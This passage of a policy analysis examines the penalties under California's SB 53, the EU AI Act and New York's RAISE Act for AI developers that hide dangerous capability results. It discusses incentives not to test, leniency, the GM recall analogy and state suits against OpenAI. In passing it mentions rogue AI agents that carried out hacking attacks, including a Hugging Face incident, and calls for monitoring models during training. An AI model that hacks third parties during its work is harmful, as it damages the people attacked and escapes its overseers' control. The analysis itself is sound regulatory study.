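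The 39% is probably too high as well, because colleagues don't decide independently. They sign the same contracts, hear the same advice from the company's lawyers and watch what happens to anyone who complains. Each may also assume that someone else will speak up. Suppose that at nine companies out of ten the staff are too frightened to report anything, and at the tenth each informed person has a 10% chance of reporting. The average is still 1% per person, but the chance of a report from 50 people is now:

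0.1 × (1 − 0.9^50) ≈ 10%

Fifty employees who share the same fears would then provide no more protection than ten who decide independently. At companies where staff are afraid to report, telling more of them about a milestone would add almost nothing until they had better legal protection or a trusted channel for reporting.

Developers have good reasons to restrict access to the prompts and transcripts from a dangerous test. But they could limit that access to 10 people and still tell 50 that the model had crossed the threshold, when it happened, and whether the company had informed the state. This would also prevent some mistaken complaints, because an employee who knows that the state has the result has no reason to report it.

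## Penalties for false and missing reports

Employees, auditors and watchdogs can reveal that a developer has hidden a capability milestone, but under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The law gives outsiders no right to sue over a missing or false report, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), so a group such as the Midas Project can complain but can't sue.

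### What each law punishes

Under California's SB 53, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Failing to test for a capability is not itself a violation, so the state can penalize it only if the developer committed to the test in its framework.

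SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that wrongly reports a model as below the biology threshold has a defence if it was honest and reasonable, but one that honestly forgets to publish the result does not. A court would presumably treat that lapse as less severe.

The penalty also applies only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the attorney general would need another law to punish a breach.

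The EU's AI Act allows much larger penalties. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently broke the Act's rules for these models, gave a misleading or incomplete answer to a formal request for information, or refused to let the Commission evaluate a model.

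Without waiting for a leak, the Commission can demand documents, test a model through an API or examine its source code, appoint independent experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act also requires developers to evaluate any model with systemic risk, so failing to test is itself a breach. But these duties mainly apply to models placed on the EU market, and it is less clear how far they cover a model that is never released outside the company.

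New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but raises the maximum for repeat violations.

| | California: SB 53 | EU: AI Act | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | European Commission | Attorney general |
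| False statement | Yes, if material | Yes, in reply to a request for information | As in California |
| Missing report | Yes | Yes, if the Act requires it | As in California |
| Breach of the developer's own framework | Yes | Not in itself, but it may be evidence of a breach of the Act | As in California |
| Failure to test | Only if the framework promised the test | Yes, for models with systemic risk | As in California |
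| Good faith | A defence for reasonable statements | No separate defence, but the Commission must find intent or negligence | As in California |

Illinois has a related law, SB 315, which Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe as inspired by SB 53. The Illinois law's main addition is audits, which are due from 2028. These could deter concealment whatever the size of the fines, because they make a hidden result more likely to be found.

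Earlier American bills had higher maximum penalties. The California State Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 lists a cut in the maximum from $10 million among the late amendments, along with the good-faith exception. New York's legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If that computing power cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

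### When a fine outweighs silence

A company that cares only about money will report a crossing if the expected fine is at least as large as the gain from silence:

p × F ≥ G

A fine deters a company from staying silent only if pF > G, where p is the chance that the company is caught and punished, F is the fine, and G is what the company gains by staying silent. If p is 0.5 and F is $1 million, the expected fine is $500,000, so the fine deters only a company that would gain less than $500,000.

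OpenAI's revenue gives a sense of scale, though published figures are uncertain. In August 2026, *The Business Times* reported annual recurring revenue above $40 billion. In September, Axios put it near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. Annual recurring revenue is recent sales projected over a full year, so neither figure is audited annual income. At those rates, OpenAI would take in $1 million about every 7 to 13 minutes.

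The gain from silence is much smaller than total revenue, because the company would have most of its customers either way. If reporting a crossing delayed a release by a week, and the delay cost 1% of that week's revenue, silence would be worth about $7.7 million at the lower revenue figure and $13.5 million at the higher one. To offset that gain, the fine would have to be about $15 million to $27 million if the chance of punishment were 50%, and $77 million to $135 million if it were 10%.

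Hiding one crossing might involve several violations, such as a false statement in the system card, a missing summary to the state and a broken promise in the framework. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. Even five maximum penalties would total only $5 million, which is less than the developer would gain from staying silent in either case.

The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, is large enough to deter a company with little chance of being caught. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, so a chance of just over 2% of paying it would outweigh a gain of $13.5 million. But a company may reasonably expect the Commission to set a first fine much lower.

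In California, the chance of being caught is probably low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law includes no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. An earlier version of the bill would have required audits from 2030, according to another California State Assembly analysis. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported in November that the attorney general's office planned to build expertise by hiring an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

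A company can also lose money when the public learns that it hid something, even if no regulator fines it. If c is the chance of exposure and L is the resulting loss of business, the condition becomes:

p × F + c × L ≥ G

If a developer that hides a milestone has a 20% chance of being exposed and losing $50 million in contracts, the expected cost of hiding it rises by $10 million. A 10% chance of a $1 million fine would add only $100,000. Business customers could make such contract losses more likely by requiring accurate system cards in their contracts and claiming damages if a card is inaccurate.

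L is hard to estimate. OpenAI's reported revenue rose between August and September, while the Hugging Face attack was still in the news. OpenAI may have lost business because of the attack but gained more elsewhere, and the two revenue figures may not be comparable. Customers might also value the ability that alarmed others, particularly in cybersecurity. A company that hid a biological capability could expect less commercial benefit if the news came out.

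### Why a heavier fine can discourage testing

A developer can't be punished for hiding a test result that it doesn't have. Several of SB 53's duties depend on what the developer has found out. The time limit for reporting an incident starts only when the developer discovers it. A developer that never assesses the risk from internal use has nothing to summarise for the state, although it may have violated its own framework.

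Heavier fines can make this problem worse. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a thorough test would find a crossing. Reporting the crossing would cost $20 million in delays and extra safeguards, and hiding it would carry a 50% chance of a fine.

| Maximum fine | What the developer does after a bad result | Expected cost of running the test |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Hides it, because the expected fine is $0.5 million | 0.30 × $0.5 million = $0.15 million |
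| $100 million | Reports it, because the expected fine is $50 million | 0.30 × $20 million = $6 million |

The larger fine makes the developer honest about its results, but it also makes the expected cost of running the test 40 times as high. If the law punishes only known crossings, skipping the test costs nothing under either fine. A selfish developer would be slightly reluctant to run the test under the smaller fine and strongly reluctant under the larger one.

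Developers also have reasons to test for dangerous capabilities. They need to know what their products can do, they want to avoid lawsuits over actual harm, and many of their employees care about safety. SB 53 also gives them some reason not to avoid testing, because a statement must be reasonable as well as honest to qualify for the good-faith exception. A developer that avoided testing for a danger and then said it had seen no evidence of that danger would have a weak claim that its statement was reasonable.

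### Making it costly not to look

The most direct remedy is to require tests and punish a developer for skipping them. In the example, the expected penalty for skipping a test would have to exceed the $6 million expected cost of running it. A missing test is fairly easy to detect. If the chance of punishment were 90%, a fine of about $6.7 million would be enough, but that is well above SB 53's maximum.

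A developer could satisfy such a rule with a weak test, so the regulator would also need to see how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability. The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis of OpenAI's federal proposals points out that even cyber and biological capabilities lack agreed evaluation methods. OpenAI would have the government develop them later, with the companies it would be measuring. Legislators could start by requiring developers to run and document the tests that already exist.

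Another remedy is to require developers to report whenever they can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This removes the advantage of not testing, because a developer without test results can't rule out a crossing. It also reduces the reward for weak elicitation. OpenAI followed this rule voluntarily with Astra.

However, cautious companies might report that every model may have reached a milestone, and regulators would learn little. A useful report would therefore include the test results, what remained uncertain, and when the developer expected to know more. The regulator could also treat the report as an admission of uncertainty and penalize the developer only for failing to follow it up, so that the duty to report doesn't give developers a new reason to claim certainty.

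### Leniency for companies that come forward

Suppose a developer discovers in March that its January system card understated a model's abilities. If the penalty is the same whether the developer reports the error or someone else finds it, the developer may stay quiet. A regulator can change this by offering a much lower fine to companies that promptly correct their reports.

The lower fine for confessing has to be smaller than the expected fine for staying silent. If the chance of being caught is 10% and the ordinary fine is $1 million, the lower fine has to be under $100,000. If the ordinary fine were $100 million, the regulator could charge nearly $10 million for a confession and still make it the cheaper choice, which is why leniency works best alongside heavy fines.

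Under the US Justice Department's long-standing leniency policy, the first company in a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Nathan Miller, 2009) found statistical evidence consistent with the policy both exposing more cartels and discouraging new ones. The comparison with AI developers is imperfect, because each member of a cartel fears that another will confess first, while a developer acting alone has no partners, though its employees might report it.

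Leniency could also encourage companies to stay silent during a profitable launch and confess afterwards. To prevent this, the discount should shrink with every week after the company learned of the error, and disappear once an outsider has reported it. A company shouldn't qualify if it knew the original statement was false when it made it. The dates in its test logs would usually show whether it knew, which is another reason to require developers to keep the logs.

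Regulators should treat honest errors more leniently, even if someone else finds them first. Heavy fines for reasonable mistakes would discourage developers from publishing precise results. A regulator could waive the penalty if the developer used reasonable elicitation methods, stated their limits and corrected the report promptly. It should still fine careless developers, who would otherwise save money by running weak tests.

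### Late recalls at General Motors

The American car industry shows that small fines can fail and that reporting can change a lot after a scandal. Carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. Like AI developers, they hold most of the evidence and decide when their findings are reportable.

General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Its engineers knew about the stalling by the mid-2000s, but the company didn't begin recalling the cars until February 2014. Its compensation fund later attributed 124 deaths to the switch. An investigation it commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas found that staff had treated the fault as a matter of customer convenience, not safety. This resembles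 an AI developer reading a capability threshold narrowly, because GM had seen the problem but classified it as one it didn't have to report.

In May 2014, General Motors agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty, then the legal maximum, for its late report. This equaled roughly two hours of the company's 2013 revenue, which was about $155 billion. In 2015, the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case, and Congress raised the maximum civil penalty to $105 million.

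Carmakers recalled about 64 million vehicles in the United States in 2014, more than twice the previous record, and General Motors accounted for a large share. The fine can't explain much of this increase, because the company also faced a criminal investigation, congressional hearings and lawsuits from victims' families. Together, the fine and these other pressures seem to have made the industry much quicker to classify a fault as a safety defect. That is encouraging for AI regulators, but it took more than a hundred deaths to produce that pressure.

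### Whether fines make promises vaguer

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking promises it wrote itself, so the company can reduce its risk by promising less. Suppose a developer adds a specific test to its framework, and there is a 10% chance it will fail to run the test properly and a 50% chance it will be fined if that happens. With a $1 million fine, the promise has an expected cost of $50,000. With a $100 million fine, the expected cost is $5 million, and the company's lawyers would probably advise deleting the promise.

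The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 were already vague before SB 53 took effect, so penalties can't be the only cause. But penalties do give companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, and xAI's trouble with its numerical limit on lying gives other companies a reason to be wary of setting one.

This is a good argument against relying heavily on fines for broken promises, but a much weaker one against fines for false statements or missing reports, because a company can't escape the duty to file truthful reports by rewriting its framework. A legislature could set high penalties for concealing results and skipping required tests, and lower ones for breaking a voluntary promise that goes beyond the legal minimum.

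The minimum also has to be specific. SB 53 requires a framework to describe "how" a developer approaches defining thresholds, which leaves room for a vague description. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how much detail to require among the design choices California still faces. If the state required every framework to name its tests, the scores that would cause concern and the date of the next assessment, a company couldn't escape liability by leaving them out.

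Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) argues that disclosure changes behaviour only when combined with enforcement and performance standards. SB 1047 would have banned deploying models that failed defined safety tests, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to describe what they do. A state-written standard would solve the problem of vague promises, but it would lock test methods into law while they are still changing quickly.

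### California's response

As of December 2026, California does not appear to have publicly imposed a penalty under SB 53. If a court upheld the Midas Project's complaints about missing risk tiers for three OpenAI releases and counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The state has pursued OpenAI's security incidents more vigorously. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta issued a subpoena to the company (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It compelled OpenAI to provide information but didn't mean that investigators had found a violation. The same day, Cheng reported that the attorney general's team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (*Rob Bonta*, 2026).

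Bonta sued OpenAI in November for public nuisance and unfair competition. In the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he argued that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". According to IBTimes UK, the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

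If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each and held both named OpenAI entities liable, the penalties would total only $400,000. But the total can depend heavily on how the court counts violations. In 2020, a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $344 million for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total to $302 million. If each customer who saw a misleading assurance about OpenAI's testing counted as a separate violation, the company could owe far more than SB 53 allows.

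A court order could matter more than fines, which are all that SB 53's penalty clause provides for. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants to force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure test environments. The unfair competition law also covers misleading public statements about testing in general, without SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk, but it would be less useful against a developer that had said nothing about an internal model.

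California also depends on the industry it regulates. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This dependence could make a future attorney general more hesitant to sue, although it didn't stop Bonta from suing one of those two companies.

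### Florida, the FTC and the EU

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under consumer protection, negligence and other laws. It sought up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The state later asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without third-party oversight (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Such an order would cost OpenAI much more than the fines. At least eight states were suing the company by November, according to the Associated Press, but those cases concern harm to ChatGPT's users, not unreported capabilities.

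On 30 September, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which could include a false claim in a system card. It usually can't fine a company for a first offence under the general ban on such practices. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. An investigation could still uncover internal test results that no outsider has seen.

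The European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and no such fine appears to be public. The Commission can request information confidentially, so a lack of announcements is weak evidence that it hasn't made any requests. A developer that gives a misleading answer to a formal request could be fined, even if its original silence broke no rule.

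### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, doesn't mention any request for higher fines.

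A monitoring duty would partly correct developers' incentive not to look, because they would have to watch for serious misconduct and the resulting records would make it harder to claim ignorance. But OpenAI's proposal covers what a model does to third parties, so a developer could still avoid testing for a biological capability.

Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could create a "moat" around established developers. He also accepted that the protections might be necessary even if they benefit OpenAI. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura's criticism has limited force for now because SB 53's main duties don't apply to smaller developers, but it would become more serious if California extended them to those developers.

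OpenAI has separately proposed that Congress copy the main state laws into federal law and then override the states. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that the state laws could be gone before the federal system works. Under OpenAI's plan, developers would have to submit models for government evaluation before release, but the evaluators couldn't block it. OpenAI also rejects a blanket exemption from liability for severe harms in the plan, but doesn't say how that liability would work.

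Anthropic has proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests. This could cost a developer far more than any state fine. If a company had $40 billion in annual revenue and a new model accounted for a tenth of it, a one-month block would cost about $330 million. But the threat of a block would also give developers a strong reason to hide bad results from the government, or to avoid tests that might produce them, unless the government's own testers could get access to the model first.
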